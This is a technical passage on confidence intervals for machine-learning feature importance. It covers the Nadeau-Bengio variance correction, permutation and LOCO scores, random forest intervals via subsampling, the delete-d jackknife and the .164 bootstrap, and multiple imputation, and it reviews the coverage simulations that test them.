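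Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on prediction error. They drew 500 data sets of 300 rows each from a collection of 20,000 images of letters, trained a classification tree and a nearest-neighbour rule, and tested true hypotheses about the error rates at the 10% level. The uncorrected test rejected these hypotheses far more than 10% of the time. With the correction, the rejection rate was close to 10%, and in the usual set-up, with nine tenths of the rows used for training, it was about 10% or slightly lower.

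### Coverage for permutation importance

Molnar and colleagues ran the main coverage test for importance scores. They generated data in two ways, with all features uniform between 0 and 1 and normal noise of variance 1:

$$y=x_1-x_2+\varepsilon,\qquad y=x_1-\sqrt{1-x_2}+x_3x_4+(x_4/10)^2+\varepsilon .$$

For each process, they drew data sets of 100 and 1,000 rows and trained linear models, regression trees and random forests, with 15 refits each. They repeated every combination 10,000 times and counted how often the 95% interval contained the learner importance, which they had computed from 10,000 separate runs. The coverages below are percentages averaged over the features.

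| Data | Learner | Rows | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear model | 100 | 23 | 63 | 27 | 70 | 94 |
| Linear | Linear model | 1,000 | 21 | 60 | 25 | 68 | 95 |
| Linear | Random forest | 100 | 39 | 88 | 44 | 92 | 95 |
| Linear | Random forest | 1,000 | 38 | 86 | 42 | 90 | 95 |
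| Linear | Tree | 100 | 42 | 90 | 52 | 97 | 95 |
| Linear | Tree | 1,000 | 34 | 81 | 42 | 90 | 95 |
| Non-linear | Linear model | 100 | 25 | 72 | 31 | 81 | 94 |
| Non-linear | Linear model | 1,000 | 21 | 59 | 25 | 67 | 95 |
| Non-linear | Random forest | 100 | 43 | 91 | 47 | 94 | 95 |
| Non-linear | Random forest | 1,000 | 38 | 86 | 41 | 89 | 95 |
| Non-linear | Tree | 100 | 56 | 96 | 68 | 99 | 94 |
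| Non-linear | Tree | 1,000 | 46 | 92 | 58 | 97 | 95 |

The correction raises coverage with subsampling from 21–56% to 59–96%. A larger data set does not help in any combination, and for trees on linear data the corrected coverage drops from 90% to 81% as the rows increase from 100 to 1,000. These numbers are the same in the first and published versions of the paper.

Molnar and colleagues recommend the correction as the best method available, and the bootstrap for analysts who would rather err on the side of wide intervals. The bootstrap can cause a problem when the learner tunes its settings by splitting its training data again, because copies of the same row can end up on both sides of that split.

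The intervals were meant to cover learner importance, which equals population importance only for the linear model on linear data, because its coefficients are right on average. There, the 60% coverage also roughly applies to the population value.

### Why the linear model does worst

It may seem strange that the linear model, which varies least from sample to sample, has the worst intervals. A calculation for the linear process explains it. Let $z_i$ be the value of $x_1$ in row $i$ minus its mean. When the analyst averages over many shuffles, the importance of $x_1$ in one refit is approximately

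$$\hat\phi_d\approx\text{constant}+2\,\overline{\varepsilon z}_{\text{train}}+2\,\overline{\varepsilon z}_{\text{test}},$$

where the bars denote averages of $\varepsilon_i z_i$ over the training and the test rows. The formula leaves out only a smaller term for the spread of $x_1$ in the test rows. A row whose noise happens to exaggerate the effect of $x_1$ raises the score if it lands in the training set, because it makes the fitted slope steeper. It also raises the score if it lands in the test set, because there it makes the model's use of $x_1$ look more valuable. Every row lands in one or the other, so all refits inherit nearly the same error.

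If the training and test sets were the same size, their averages would always add up to the same number, and the refits would hardly differ. When 63.2% of the rows are used for training, the correlation between refits is about 0.9, whereas the Nadeau-Bengio assumption gives 0.37.

Each refit uses its own shuffles, so shuffling noise makes the refits differ more. With five shuffles per refit, the correlation falls to about 0.8, and the predicted coverage is 21% without the correction and 59% with it. The simulation with 1,000 rows gave 21% and 60%. With very many shuffles per refit, the predicted coverage of the corrected interval is only about 41%. Using more shuffles to get a steadier score therefore makes the interval worse, because shuffling noise helped keep it wide.

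Refits of a single tree, by contrast, differ a lot and are less correlated, because small changes in the training rows can change the tree's splits. This makes $S^2$ larger, and with the bootstrap the corrected interval is sometimes wider than necessary. Coverage of 97% or 99% for trees is a sign of this excess width.

A second simulation in the published paper fits this explanation. It concerns partial dependence, a curve that shows the average prediction at each value of one feature. In the first simulation, the corrected subsampling intervals for the linear model's curves had between 80% and 84% coverage. In the second, Molnar and colleagues used a linear process in which the noise had only a fifth of the standard deviation of the signal, and coverage was 95% for both 200 and 1,000 rows. With so little noise, a linear model is almost the same whichever rows train it, which is what Nadeau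 and Bengio assume.

Neither simulation included LOCO. Burk and colleagues offer the correction for LOCO and other scores in xplainfi, but they describe its use beyond PFI as experimental and note that nobody has specifically examined it for LOCO. A LOCO score depends on two trained models instead of one, so the correlation between scores from different refits may differ from PFI's.

### The number of refits

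When Molnar and colleagues raised the number of refits from 2 to 30, the intervals got narrower and coverage got worse. This happens because the uncorrected interval uses $S^2/m$, which goes to zero as the number of refits $m$ grows. The true variance of the mean never falls below $r\sigma^2$, since refits can't add information that the data set doesn't contain.

If the Nadeau-Bengio value of $r$ were exactly right, the uncorrected 95% interval with 63.2% training data would have the following coverage.

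| Refits | Uncorrected coverage |
|---|---|
| 2 | 93% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 30 | 36% |
| 100 | 20% |

With two refits, the t-distribution multiplier is 12.7, so the interval is too wide to be useful despite its high coverage.

The corrected interval would have 95% coverage for any number of refits if $r$ were right. When the true correlation is higher, its coverage also falls as refits are added. For the linear model with five shuffles, the calculation above gives 70% coverage with 5 refits, 59% with 15 and 57% with 30. Coverage falls little after 15 refits because the term $n_2/n_1$ keeps the interval from shrinking much further.

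Molnar and colleagues settle on 10 to 20 refits. With fewer than 10, the intervals were wide and the average score was unstable. Above 20, the width hardly changed. Nadeau and Bengio had already found that more than 15 refits added little to the power of their tests. xplainfi warns users who request the correction with fewer than 10 refits.

### Quantiles over refits

A simpler interval runs from the value that cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the refits' scores to the value that cuts off the highest 2.5%. In its online guide, mlr-org compares this interval with the other two, using 15 refits of a random forest and the same simulation as in its LOCO analysis.

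| Method | $x_1$ (score 6.48) | $x_4$ (score −0.0010) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6.32 to 6.63 | −0.0016 to −0.0004 |
| Quantiles | 6.11 to 6.88 | −0.0033 to 0.0007 |
| Corrected | 6.03 to 6.92 | −0.0027 to 0.0008 |

The permutation importance of $x_4$ is exactly zero for every model, and so for the learner, because the feature is independent of the outcome and of the other features, and shuffling it leaves the distribution of the rows unchanged. The uncorrected interval for $x_4$ lies entirely below zero, with a p-value of 0.005, while the other two intervals contain zero. For $x_1$, model bias puts all three intervals below the population importance, which is 8 if the features have variance 1.

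Burk and colleagues remark that in a similar example the quantiles fall between the uncorrected and the corrected intervals, but this depends on the settings. Quantiles describe how much the scores of single refits vary, while the uncorrected and corrected intervals describe the uncertainty of the mean score. With 15 refits and about two thirds of the rows for training, the quantile range is nearly as wide as the corrected interval, and for $x_4$ it is wider. With 25 refits and 90% of the rows for training, the quantile range would be about twice as wide as the corrected interval if the scores are roughly normal, because small test sets make single scores noisy.

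The quantile range does not shrink towards zero as the number of refits grows, which makes it safer than the uncorrected interval. But it does not account for the error that all refits share. If the refits have a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9, as they do for the linear model, their scores and the quantiles lie close together, even if they are all far from the learner importance. mlr-org therefore presents the quantiles as a description of variability, not a formal method of inference.

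### The missing exact correction

Estimating the correlation from the data would be better than assuming it, but there is a limit to how well this can work. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no formula gives a correct estimate of that variance on average for every distribution of the data. For example, suppose that all refits on one data set give importance scores near 0.5. The true learner importance could be 0.5, or it could be 0.3 with a data set that raises all the scores by 0.2. Only a second data set could distinguish these cases.

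The theorem allows estimates that are too large on average, and Nadeau and Bengio also propose one of these. Their method splits the data into two random halves, runs the whole refitting procedure separately in each, and takes half the squared difference between the two average scores. Because the halves share no rows, this difference includes the error that refits on the same data set have in common. The method repeats this with new random halves and averages the results. Nadeau and Bengio found five to ten repetitions sufficient.

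The models in each half train on fewer rows, so their scores should vary more than scores from the full data and make the interval too wide. With 1,000 rows and test sets of 100, each model would train on 400 rows instead of 900. Ten repetitions with 15 refits per half add 300 training runs. Molnar and colleagues did not include this method in their simulations, so its coverage for importance scores is still an open question.

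Molnar and colleagues point to nested cross-validation, which Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani developed for prediction error, as an alternative to their own method. The procedure holds out one fold, runs a complete cross-validation on the remaining rows, and compares the result with the average loss on the held-out fold. Over many repetitions, these differences show how far a cross-validated estimate tends to be from its target. Molnar and colleagues estimate that nested cross-validation takes up to 1,000 times as much computation as their method. If their method takes a quarter of an hour for 15 refits, nested cross-validation could take about ten days.

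## Intervals for random forests and other ensembles

A random forest consists of hundreds of decision trees, each trained on its own resample of the data. A fitted forest therefore already provides hundreds of refits, and every row was left out of some trees' training data. Intervals for forests and similar ensembles use these trees instead of new data or a separate test set.

The spread between the trees' scores doesn't give the standard error directly, because the trees share rows, as refits on resampled data do. Knowing which rows each tree trained on is more useful. Wager, Hastie and Efron (2014), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, estimated standard errors for a forest's predictions with the jackknife, which recomputes an estimate with rows left out. Leaving out a row requires no new training, because the jackknife can average the trees that weren't trained on it. Applied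 directly, their method needs a number of trees proportional to $n^{1.5}$, where $n$ is the number of rows, so ten times as many rows need about 32 times as many trees. The method applies to predictions, whereas importance is a change in prediction error and needs other methods.

### Out-of-bag rows and the double bootstrap

In the standard algorithm, each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, and the 36.8% of rows that it misses on average are its out-of-bag rows. The permutation importance in Breiman and Cutler's original software shuffles feature $j$ among the out-of-bag rows of one tree, measures the rise in that tree's loss, and averages over the $T$ trees:

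$$\hat\phi_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|O_t|}\sum_{i\in O_t}\left[L(Y_i,h_t(\tilde X_i))-L(Y_i,h_t(X_i))\right],$$

where $h_t$ is tree $t$, $O_t$ is its set of out-of-bag rows, and $\tilde X_i$ is row $i$ with the shuffled value. The forest's averaged prediction does not appear in the formula. The score is a mean of the importances of single trees, the order of averaging that Paillard and colleagues advise against.

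Ishwaran and Lu (2018), in *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest regression*, explain why bootstrapping the whole procedure fails as a way to get a standard error. This bootstrap draws $n$ rows with replacement, grows a new forest on them, computes the importance, and repeats. The resampled data contain duplicates, and every tree then draws its own bootstrap sample from those data. If a row occurs three times and a tree draws only one of the copies, the program treats the other two as out-of-bag, although the tree trained on an identical row.

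The size of the leak follows from a short calculation. The number of copies of a row in the resampled data has approximately a Poisson distribution with mean 1. A tree misses all $\ell$ copies of a row with probability $e^{-\ell}$. The share of the original rows that are in the resampled data but truly out-of-bag is therefore

$$\sum_{\ell\ge 1}e^{-\ell}\,\frac{e^{-1}}{\ell!}\approx 0.164,$$

instead of 0.368. By the same reasoning, 47% of the entries that the program labels out-of-bag have a copy in the tree's training sample. A deep tree reproduces the outcomes of those rows, noise included, so the loss before shuffling is too low and the importance too high.

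Ishwaran and Lu correct the bootstrap by counting a row as out-of-bag only if the tree used none of its copies, and by counting it only once. They call this the .164 bootstrap. In a forest of 1,000 trees, each row is out-of-bag for only about 164 trees instead of 368. Each repetition also requires a complete forest grown on $n$ rows, so a standard error from 100 repetitions requires 100 extra forests.

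### Subsampling and the delete-d jackknife

Drawing rows without replacement avoids duplicates altogether. In the subsampling method, the analyst draws $b$ of the $n$ rows, with $b$ much smaller than $n$, grows a forest on them and computes its importance score $\hat\phi_k$. She does this $K$ times. The variance of a score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rows, so she multiplies the variance of the $K$ scores by $b/n$:

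$$\hat v_{\text{sub}}=\frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat\phi_k-\bar\phi\right)^2,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the mean of the $K$ scores. The delete-d jackknife, named for the $d=n-b$ rows that each forest omits, uses the same small forests but measures their distance from the score $\hat\phi$ of the full forest:

$$\hat v_{\text{del}}=\frac{b}{n-b}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat\phi_k-\hat\phi\right)^2.$$

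In both cases the interval is $\hat\phi\pm z\sqrt{\hat v}$, with $z=1.645$ for 90% and $1.96$ for 95%.

The two formulas differ most for strong features. A forest grown on 16 rows can learn little, so its scores for a strong feature lie well below the score from a forest grown on 250. Suppose the small forests' scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.60, while the full forest's score is 1.00. Subsampling gives a standard error of 0.15 and a 90% interval from 0.75 to 1.25. The delete-d formula adds the squared shortfall, $(1.00 - 0.40)^2$, to the variance, which can only widen the interval. Here it raises the standard error to 0.22, and the interval runs from 0.64 to 1.36.

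Both formulas work even when the loss cannot be computed row by row, unlike the interval from per-row loss differences. Ishwaran and Lu rely on this for survival data, where they measure accuracy by the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of survival the model predicts correctly. They studied 2,231 patients with heart failure, 742 of whom died, and computed 95% intervals for 39 variables from 1,000 subsamples of about 47 patients. Small subsamples save much computation because the time needed to compare all pairs grows with the square of the number of patients. Blood urea nitrogen, exercise time and peak oxygen uptake had by far the largest scores. The interval for sex also lay above zero, which they found notable because researchers often overlook sex as a predictor of heart failure.

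### How often the forest intervals cover

Ishwaran and Lu tested the three methods on twelve regression models, one of them pure noise, and repeated every simulation 250 times. Each data set had 250 rows and 20 independent features, each forest had 250 trees, and each standard error came from 100 subsamples or bootstrap samples. The subsamples had about 16 rows ($\sqrt n$) or 63 rows ($n^{3/4}$).

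With subsamples of 16 rows, the 90% intervals from subsampling, delete-d and the bootstrap all had coverage above 90% for weak features. For strong features, the subsampling intervals were too narrow, and the delete-d intervals did much better. With subsamples of 63 rows, mean coverage was 92% for subsampling and 97% for the other two methods. The bootstrap was the most accurate of the three with 16 rows and the least accurate with 63, and it took hundreds of times as long as subsampling.

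The mean coverage of 92% is less reassuring than it looks. If the importance score were a plain average over rows, the factor $b/(n-b)$ would give the right variance on average, and $b/n$ would give one that is 25% too small when 63 of 250 rows are drawn. Subsampling nevertheless covers slightly too often, which suggests that two errors offset each other, since all the methods overestimate the variance for weak features. The mean also hides how well the intervals cover the features that matter most, because 185 of the 240 features in the twelve models have no effect and dominate the average.

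In ten classification simulations, the delete-d intervals had better coverage than the subsampling intervals, even with the larger subsamples. Ishwaran and Lu recommend the delete-d jackknife because it outperforms subsampling when subsamples are small, and they suggest a subsample size of $b=\sqrt n$ to save computation. They also advise against using misclassification error as the loss. On a breast cancer data set, the out-of-bag misclassification rate still fluctuated after 20,000 trees, whereas the Brier score, a squared error for predicted probabilities, was stable.

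Formally, these intervals target the limit that the score approaches as the number of rows and trees grows without bound. No formula gives that limit for the simulated models, so Ishwaran and Lu averaged the scores of forests grown on 1,000 fresh data sets of 250 rows. This average is learner importance for 250 rows. The simulations therefore support the intervals as estimates of the average score from forests grown on 250 rows, and the intervals don't account for any bias the forest has at that size.

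Researchers also use these intervals to select variables, which is more demanding. In *Variable selection in social-environmental data*, Handorf, Yin and colleagues (2020) looked for ten true predictors among 1,000 census variables. With a Bonferroni correction for the 1,000 variables, they kept a variable if its 99.995% interval lay above zero. Such an interval extends about four standard errors to each side, so its accuracy depends on the normal approximation holding far into the tails, which a test of 90% coverage hardly checks. Many census variables are also near-duplicates of one another. The forests often selected a large number of variables, and Handorf and colleagues tried adding a separate regression step to reduce it.

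### The central limit theorem for forest importance

All these intervals assume that the importance score is approximately normal. Ishwaran and Lu checked this by simulation with 2,500 rows, and the 95th percentile of the standardised scores was typically within 0.02 of the normal value of 1.645. The first proof came later. Föge, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *A Central Limit Theorem for the Permutation Importance Measure*, show that the out-of-bag score is asymptotically normal around the population permutation importance, under these conditions:

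- The true function is a bounded sum of one function per feature, so there are no interactions.
- The features are independent and uniformly distributed, and the noise in the outcome is bounded.
- Each tree draws its rows without replacement, and the number of trees is itself random.
- Shuffling never leaves a value in its own row.
- Within every box-shaped region of the feature space, the best single split removes at least a fixed share $\lambda$ of the function's variance.
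- The importance of the feature is greater than zero.

The theorem also restricts the size of the forest. The number of trees times the number of out-of-bag rows per tree must grow more slowly than $a_n^{\phi}$, where $a_n$ is the number of rows that each tree trains on and

$$\phi=\frac{-\log_2(1-\lambda)}{1-\log_2(1-\lambda)}.$$

For a linear function of ten equally strong features, $\lambda$ is 0.075 and $\phi$ is about 0.10. With a thousand times as many rows, the theorem would allow the product to only roughly double. In an ordinary forest each tree leaves out a fixed share of the rows, so the product grows a thousandfold even if the number of trees stays the same. The theorem therefore applies to forests with very few trees or very few out-of-bag rows, not the ones that standard software grows. Föge and colleagues present it as a contribution to theory, not as a basis for testing. The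 theorem also doesn't show that the delete-d formula estimates the variance correctly, which is necessary for correct coverage.

The theorem does give the centre of the distribution, which for an additive function is $2\,\text{Var}(m_j(X_j))$, where $m_j$ is feature $j$'s part of the function. This agrees with the rule that permutation importance is twice LOCO for a linear predictor with independent features. Ishwaran and Lu had derived a limit with an extra term for strong features that depends on the noise in the outcome. The term seems to arise because they assume that a single tree's predictions converge to the true function, which is impossible for trees whose leaves each contain one noisy row. Without that assumption, the noise adds the same amount to the loss before and after shuffling, so the term cancels.

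### Missing data

The delete-d intervals are available in the R package randomForestSRC, which had more than 900,000 downloads by July 2025 (Föge and Pauly, 2025). Most analysts fill in missing values before growing a forest, and *Confidence Intervals for Random Forest Permutation Importance with Missing Data* tests how this affects coverage. Föge and Pauly reused the twelve regression models with 100, 250 and 500 rows and deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the values, either completely at random or more often in rows where one particular feature was below its median. This made 216 settings, with 1,000 runs each.

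Three programs filled in the missing values: mice by regression on the other columns, missRanger with random forests, and mixgb with boosted trees. In single imputation, the program fills in each missing value once, and the analyst computes the 95% interval as if the data had been complete. Coverage fell as the share of missing values rose. For moderately important features, it was below 50% after missRanger, even with 250 or 500 rows. When the deletions were completely random and 30% or 50% of values were missing, coverage could fall below 50% with the other programs too, and it came close to zero after missRanger. Coverage fell least for noise features, but it also dropped below 90% for them when half the values were missing.

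Föge and Pauly then adapted Rubin's rule, the standard way to combine results from several imputations. The analyst fills the gaps $R$ times with different plausible values, grows a forest on each completed data set, and averages the $R$ importance scores. The variance is

$$\hat v_{\text{Rubin}}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat v_r+\left(1+\frac{1}{R}\right)B,$$

where $\hat v_r$ is the delete-d variance on completed data set $r$ and $B$ is the sample variance of the $R$ scores. In an invented example, five completed data sets give scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and each has a delete-d variance of 0.02. Then $B$ is 0.025 and the total variance is $0.02+1.2\times0.025=0.05$. The 95% interval widens from about ±0.28 to ±0.44.

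With five imputations, Rubin's rule kept coverage for important features at 90% or more when there were at least 250 rows and 30% of the values were missing in the pattern that depended on another feature. Under completely random deletion, it was reliable only at 10% missing, and mice did better than mixgb. No method was reliable with half the values missing. A probable reason is that the rule widens the interval but does not move its centre. The simulated features are independent, so the other features contain no information about a missing value, and the filled-in values are noise unless the program also uses the outcome. This noise weakens the feature's relation to the outcome, so its importance comes out too low on every completed data set.

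All the intervals undercovered with 100 rows, and Föge and Pauly advise against using them at that size. Part of this shortfall may come from how they tested coverage. They describe the true scores as averages over complete data sets of 250 rows. If they used the same true scores at every sample size, they checked the 100-row intervals against scores from forests grown on 250 rows, which learn more from most features.

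On five real data sets with 10% of the values deleted, the effect of imputation varied too much to support a general recommendation. On the wine data, some Rubin intervals were two to three times as wide as those from other methods.

### Minipatch ensembles

Subsampling requires many additional forests. A faster method uses only the existing forest. It scores each row with the trees that did not train on it and treats the resulting loss differences as independent, even though each row helps train the trees that score the others. *Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests* (2022) reports that an interval of this kind for a forest's prediction error tends to undercover.

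The dependence becomes weaker if each member trains on few rows, since no single row then has much influence on the ensemble. Gan and colleagues used this idea in 2022 for LOCO-MP, where MP stands for minipatch, a small random set of rows and columns. Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*, set out the procedure for a data set of $n$ rows and $p$ features:

1. Draw $K$ minipatches, each a random choice of $n_0$ rows and $p_0$ features.
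2. Train the same kind of model on each minipatch. The final predictor is the average of all $K$ models.
3. For each row $i$, average the predictions of the models whose minipatch does not contain row $i$. Call this $\hat f_{-i}(X_i)$.
4. For each row $i$ and feature $j$, average the predictions of the models whose minipatch contains neither. Call this $\hat f_{-i}^{-j}(X_i)$.
5. Compute the loss difference $\Delta_{ij}=L(Y_i,\hat f_{-i}^{-j}(X_i))-L(Y_i,\hat f_{-i}(X_i))$.
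6. The importance of feature $j$ is the mean $\bar\Delta_j$ over all $n$ rows, and the interval is $\bar\Delta_j\pm z\,\hat\sigma_j/\sqrt n$, where $\hat\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the $\Delta_{ij}$.

Steps 3 to 6 need no further training and no test set. One of Cheng and Zheng's simulations uses data with 200 rows and 50 features, and 18,000 minipatches of 69 rows and 15 features each. About 11,800 models are trained without a given row, and about 8,250 of those are also trained without a given feature.

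Intervals built this way are valid for large samples if the minipatches are small enough and there are enough of them. For an arbitrary base model, the number of rows per minipatch must grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. Minipatches can be larger for models that change little when one training row changes, such as ridge regression (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients). The simulations use $n^{0.8}$ rows for every base model, which is 69 rows when $n = 200$, compared with $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$. The guarantee therefore does not cover the simulations with decision trees, which are not among the stable models that Cheng and Zheng list.

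The interval is for the LOCO importance of a feature to the fitted ensemble, which can differ greatly from its population importance. Consider a linear outcome with independent features of variance 1, and suppose that each small model learns the right coefficients for the features it has. If feature $j$ is in a share $q$ of the minipatches, the averaged prediction contains only $q\beta_jX_j$. The ensemble's LOCO for the feature is then about

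$$\beta_j^2\left[1-(1-q)^2\right],$$

whereas the population LOCO is $\beta_j^2$.

| Share of minipatches with the feature | Ensemble's LOCO as a share of the population's |
|---|---|
| 4.8% (24 of 500 features) | 9% |
| 30% (15 of 50 features) | 51% |
| 90% | 99% |

An interval that is exactly right for the ensemble can lie far below the population value. Comparisons that count how often LOCO-MP covers population importance therefore test it against a quantity it was not designed to cover.

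### Adaptive sampling of features

Drawing features at random also hurts the predictions when only a few features matter. If five of 500 features have an effect and each minipatch has 24 features, about 78% of the models train on noise alone. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (Liu and Zheng, 2026) describes a method that draws promising features more often. The method starts with equal probabilities, computes the LOCO scores from the minipatches, and makes each feature's new probability roughly proportional to its score. Before scaling, it subtracts the lowest score from every score and adds a small constant, so that every feature can still be drawn. It also caps the probabilities so that enough minipatches omit even the strongest features, because LOCO needs models trained without a feature to compute its score.

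Cheng and Zheng's method, LOCO-AdaMP, puts an interval around the scores of the final round. It runs five rounds, with 2,000 minipatches in each of the first four and 10,000 in the last, and a cap of 90%. The interval formula is the one in step 6, but the proof is different because a left-out row still influences the last round's models through the earlier scores, which determined which features those models received. They prove that one row's effect on the sampling probabilities becomes negligible in large samples.

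The conditions in their proof are far from the settings in which they use the method. With five rounds, the number of rows must be much larger than the 32nd power of the expected number of features per minipatch. For 15 features per minipatch, that is more than $10^{37}$ rows. The conditions in a proof are often much stronger than a method needs in practice, but the evidence for the intervals at realistic sample sizes has to come from simulation.

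In that simulation, Cheng and Zheng computed 90% intervals for the weakest of five useful features and for one noise feature. They used data sets of 200 to 2,000 rows with 50 or 500 features and three base models (ridge regression, decision trees and kernel ridge regression). The outcome was linear in independent features, linear with a correlation of 0.9 between the two tested features, or non-linear. Over 100 replicates per setting, coverage was at or above 90% in most settings and below it in a few.

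Some of the shortfall is measurement error, because Cheng and Zheng had to estimate the true importance from 10,000 fresh test rows. At 2,000 training rows, the error in that estimate would by itself lower the measured coverage of a perfect 90% interval to about 87%. After they corrected for this, coverage was nominal in almost all settings. But with 100 replicates, each coverage figure has a standard error of three percentage points, so a method with 85% coverage could easily appear to have nominal coverage. They did not test the other four useful features, on which the ensemble relies more.

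The reduced model here averages the final-round models that happen to omit the feature, with the sampling probabilities of the other features unchanged. If an analyst instead removed the column and reran all five rounds, a correlated feature could take its place in the minipatches, and the loss would rise less. Cheng and Zheng prefer their version because it isolates what the feature contributes to the ensemble they trained. Someone deciding whether to stop collecting a variable would need the importance from the complete rerun, but the interval is not for that quantity.

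### Intervals for interactions

Minipatches can also measure how much two features matter together. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, define the interaction score of features $j$ and $k$ as

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk}=\Delta_j+\Delta_k-\Delta_{jk},$$

where $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_k$ are the LOCO scores of the single features and $\Delta_{jk}$ is the rise in loss when both are missing. If the outcome is the product of two independent standard normal features plus noise, removing either feature raises the squared error by 1, and so does removing both. The interaction score is $1+1-1=1$. If two features are instead exact copies of each other and together account for a variance of 1, removing one costs nothing and removing both costs 1, so the score is −1. Little and colleagues therefore read positive scores as interactions and negative scores as pairs that are important but correlated. A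 pair that both interacts and overlaps can end up near zero, and a narrow interval around zero would not rule out either.

Little and colleagues give two intervals for the interaction score of a pair of features. Each is a mean of per-row scores plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The first interval splits the data and trains four models on the first part: one with both features, two that each leave out one feature, and one without both. Its target is the interaction score of those four models. The second uses minipatches, and its target is the score of the ensemble trained on all rows. It needs no further training, but it can only use models that omit both features, about half of them when each minipatch has 15 of 50 features. They prove that the coverage of both intervals approaches the nominal level as the number of rows grows. For minipatches, the proof again requires the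 number of rows in each to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

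## Intervals for importance in the population, and the problem at zero

The intervals for fitted models, refits and ensembles all don't account for model bias. An interval for population importance needs a score whose model bias shrinks faster than its standard error. Such scores exist, but the usual interval around them fails when the true importance is zero or close to it, which is the case that matters most for feature selection.

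### Model bias with 10,000 rows

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, simulated 100 data sets of 10,000 rows from

$$Y=X^2\left(X+\tfrac{7}{5}\right)+\tfrac{25}{9}Z^2+\varepsilon,$$

where $X$ and $Z$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise has variance 1. Under squared error, the population LOCO of $X$ is 0.32. With additive models, which fit a smooth curve per feature, the intervals for this value had 98% coverage. With random forests at their default settings, coverage was 0%. The formula for these intervals sets a minimum width, so the forest's score must have been off by more than a quarter of the true value in every data set.

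Linear models with polynomial terms for $X$ had 100% coverage, although they cannot represent the effect of $Z$. The models with and without $X$ miss this effect equally, so their errors cancel, as in Zhao and Williamson's formula for the LOCO gap. The bias therefore does not depend on accuracy alone.

Correlated features make the forest's bias worse. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, used a linear outcome with a coefficient of 5 for one feature and −2 for each of 20 others. The forest's LOCO score fell further below the true value as the correlation between the features rose, and three R packages gave the same result. Fitting a linear regression and then a forest to its residuals removed most of this bias here, but only because the true function was linear.

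Verdinelli and Wasserman use the term "variability interval" for an interval around a biased score, because it covers the average of the estimates (learner importance) rather than the population value.

### The bias that shuffling adds

Permutation importance has a bias of its own when features are correlated, even if the learner's predictions are right on average at every point. Molnar and colleagues derive its size under squared error. Let $\text{Var}\,\hat f(x)$ be the variance of the prediction at point $x$ across training samples. The learner importance then differs from the population importance by

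$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_{\hat f}]-\psi=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}\,\hat f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}\,\hat f(X)\right].$$

The right-hand side compares how unstable the predictions are on shuffled rows and on real rows. If feature $j$ is independent of the others, shuffled rows follow the same distribution as real ones and the bias is zero. If feature $j$ is correlated with the others, shuffling produces unusual combinations of feature values, on which models trained on different samples tend to disagree.

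For a linear regression on two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ training rows, the formula gives a bias of about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With 100 rows and a noise variance of 1, a feature with no effect gets an average score of 0.007 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.085 at 0.9 and 0.99 at 0.99. The last score is as high as the population importance of an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.7.

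The linear model's bias halves when the number of rows doubles. A flexible model's bias is not guaranteed to shrink this way, because the model has no training rows in the empty regions. Molnar and colleagues point out that the formula assumes predictions are right on average, which is unreasonable in those regions.

Conditional importance avoids this bias, since its replacement values keep the rows realistic. With an unbiased learner and squared error, Molnar and colleagues prove that it is right on average. But most learners are biased, and for any fitted model the conditional importance equals

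$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Cov}(f,\hat f\mid X_{-j})\right],$$

where $f$ is the true function. Suppose that a cautious learner finds only 80% of the slope of feature $j$ and gets everything else right. The covariance, and with it the conditional importance, comes out at 80% of the true value. LOCO loses much less. If the reduced model is perfect, the missing 20% of the slope costs only $0.2^2$, or 4%, of the true LOCO. An error in the model enters conditional importance in proportion to its size, while it enters LOCO as a square, and squares of small errors are much smaller. The main method for population intervals relies on this difference.

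### The loss in best achievable predictiveness

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define importance without reference to any fitted model. Let $V(f)$ measure how well a function $f$ predicts the outcome in the population, with larger values being better. Let $f_0$ be the function that maximises $V$ among all functions of the features, and $f_{0,-j}$ the maximiser among functions that ignore feature $j$. The importance of the feature is

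$$\psi_j=V(f_0)-V(f_{0,-j}).$$

This importance cannot be negative, because $f_0$ need not use the feature. The measure $V$ can be $R^2$, classification accuracy, the AUC, or a scaled form of cross-entropy, and the definition also applies to groups of features. Averaging these differences in $V$ over subsets of the other features gives a population version of Shapley-based importance.

For $R^2$, the best predictor is the average outcome given the features, $\mu(X)$, and without feature $j$ it is $\mu_{-j}(X_{-j})$. With $\sigma_Y^2$ for the variance of the outcome,

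$$\psi_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\mu(X))^2\right]}{\sigma_Y^2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu(X)-\mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\right]}{\sigma_Y^2}.$$

This is the population LOCO divided by the variance of the outcome. The analyst estimates it as the difference between the $R^2$ values of the two fitted models on held-out rows.

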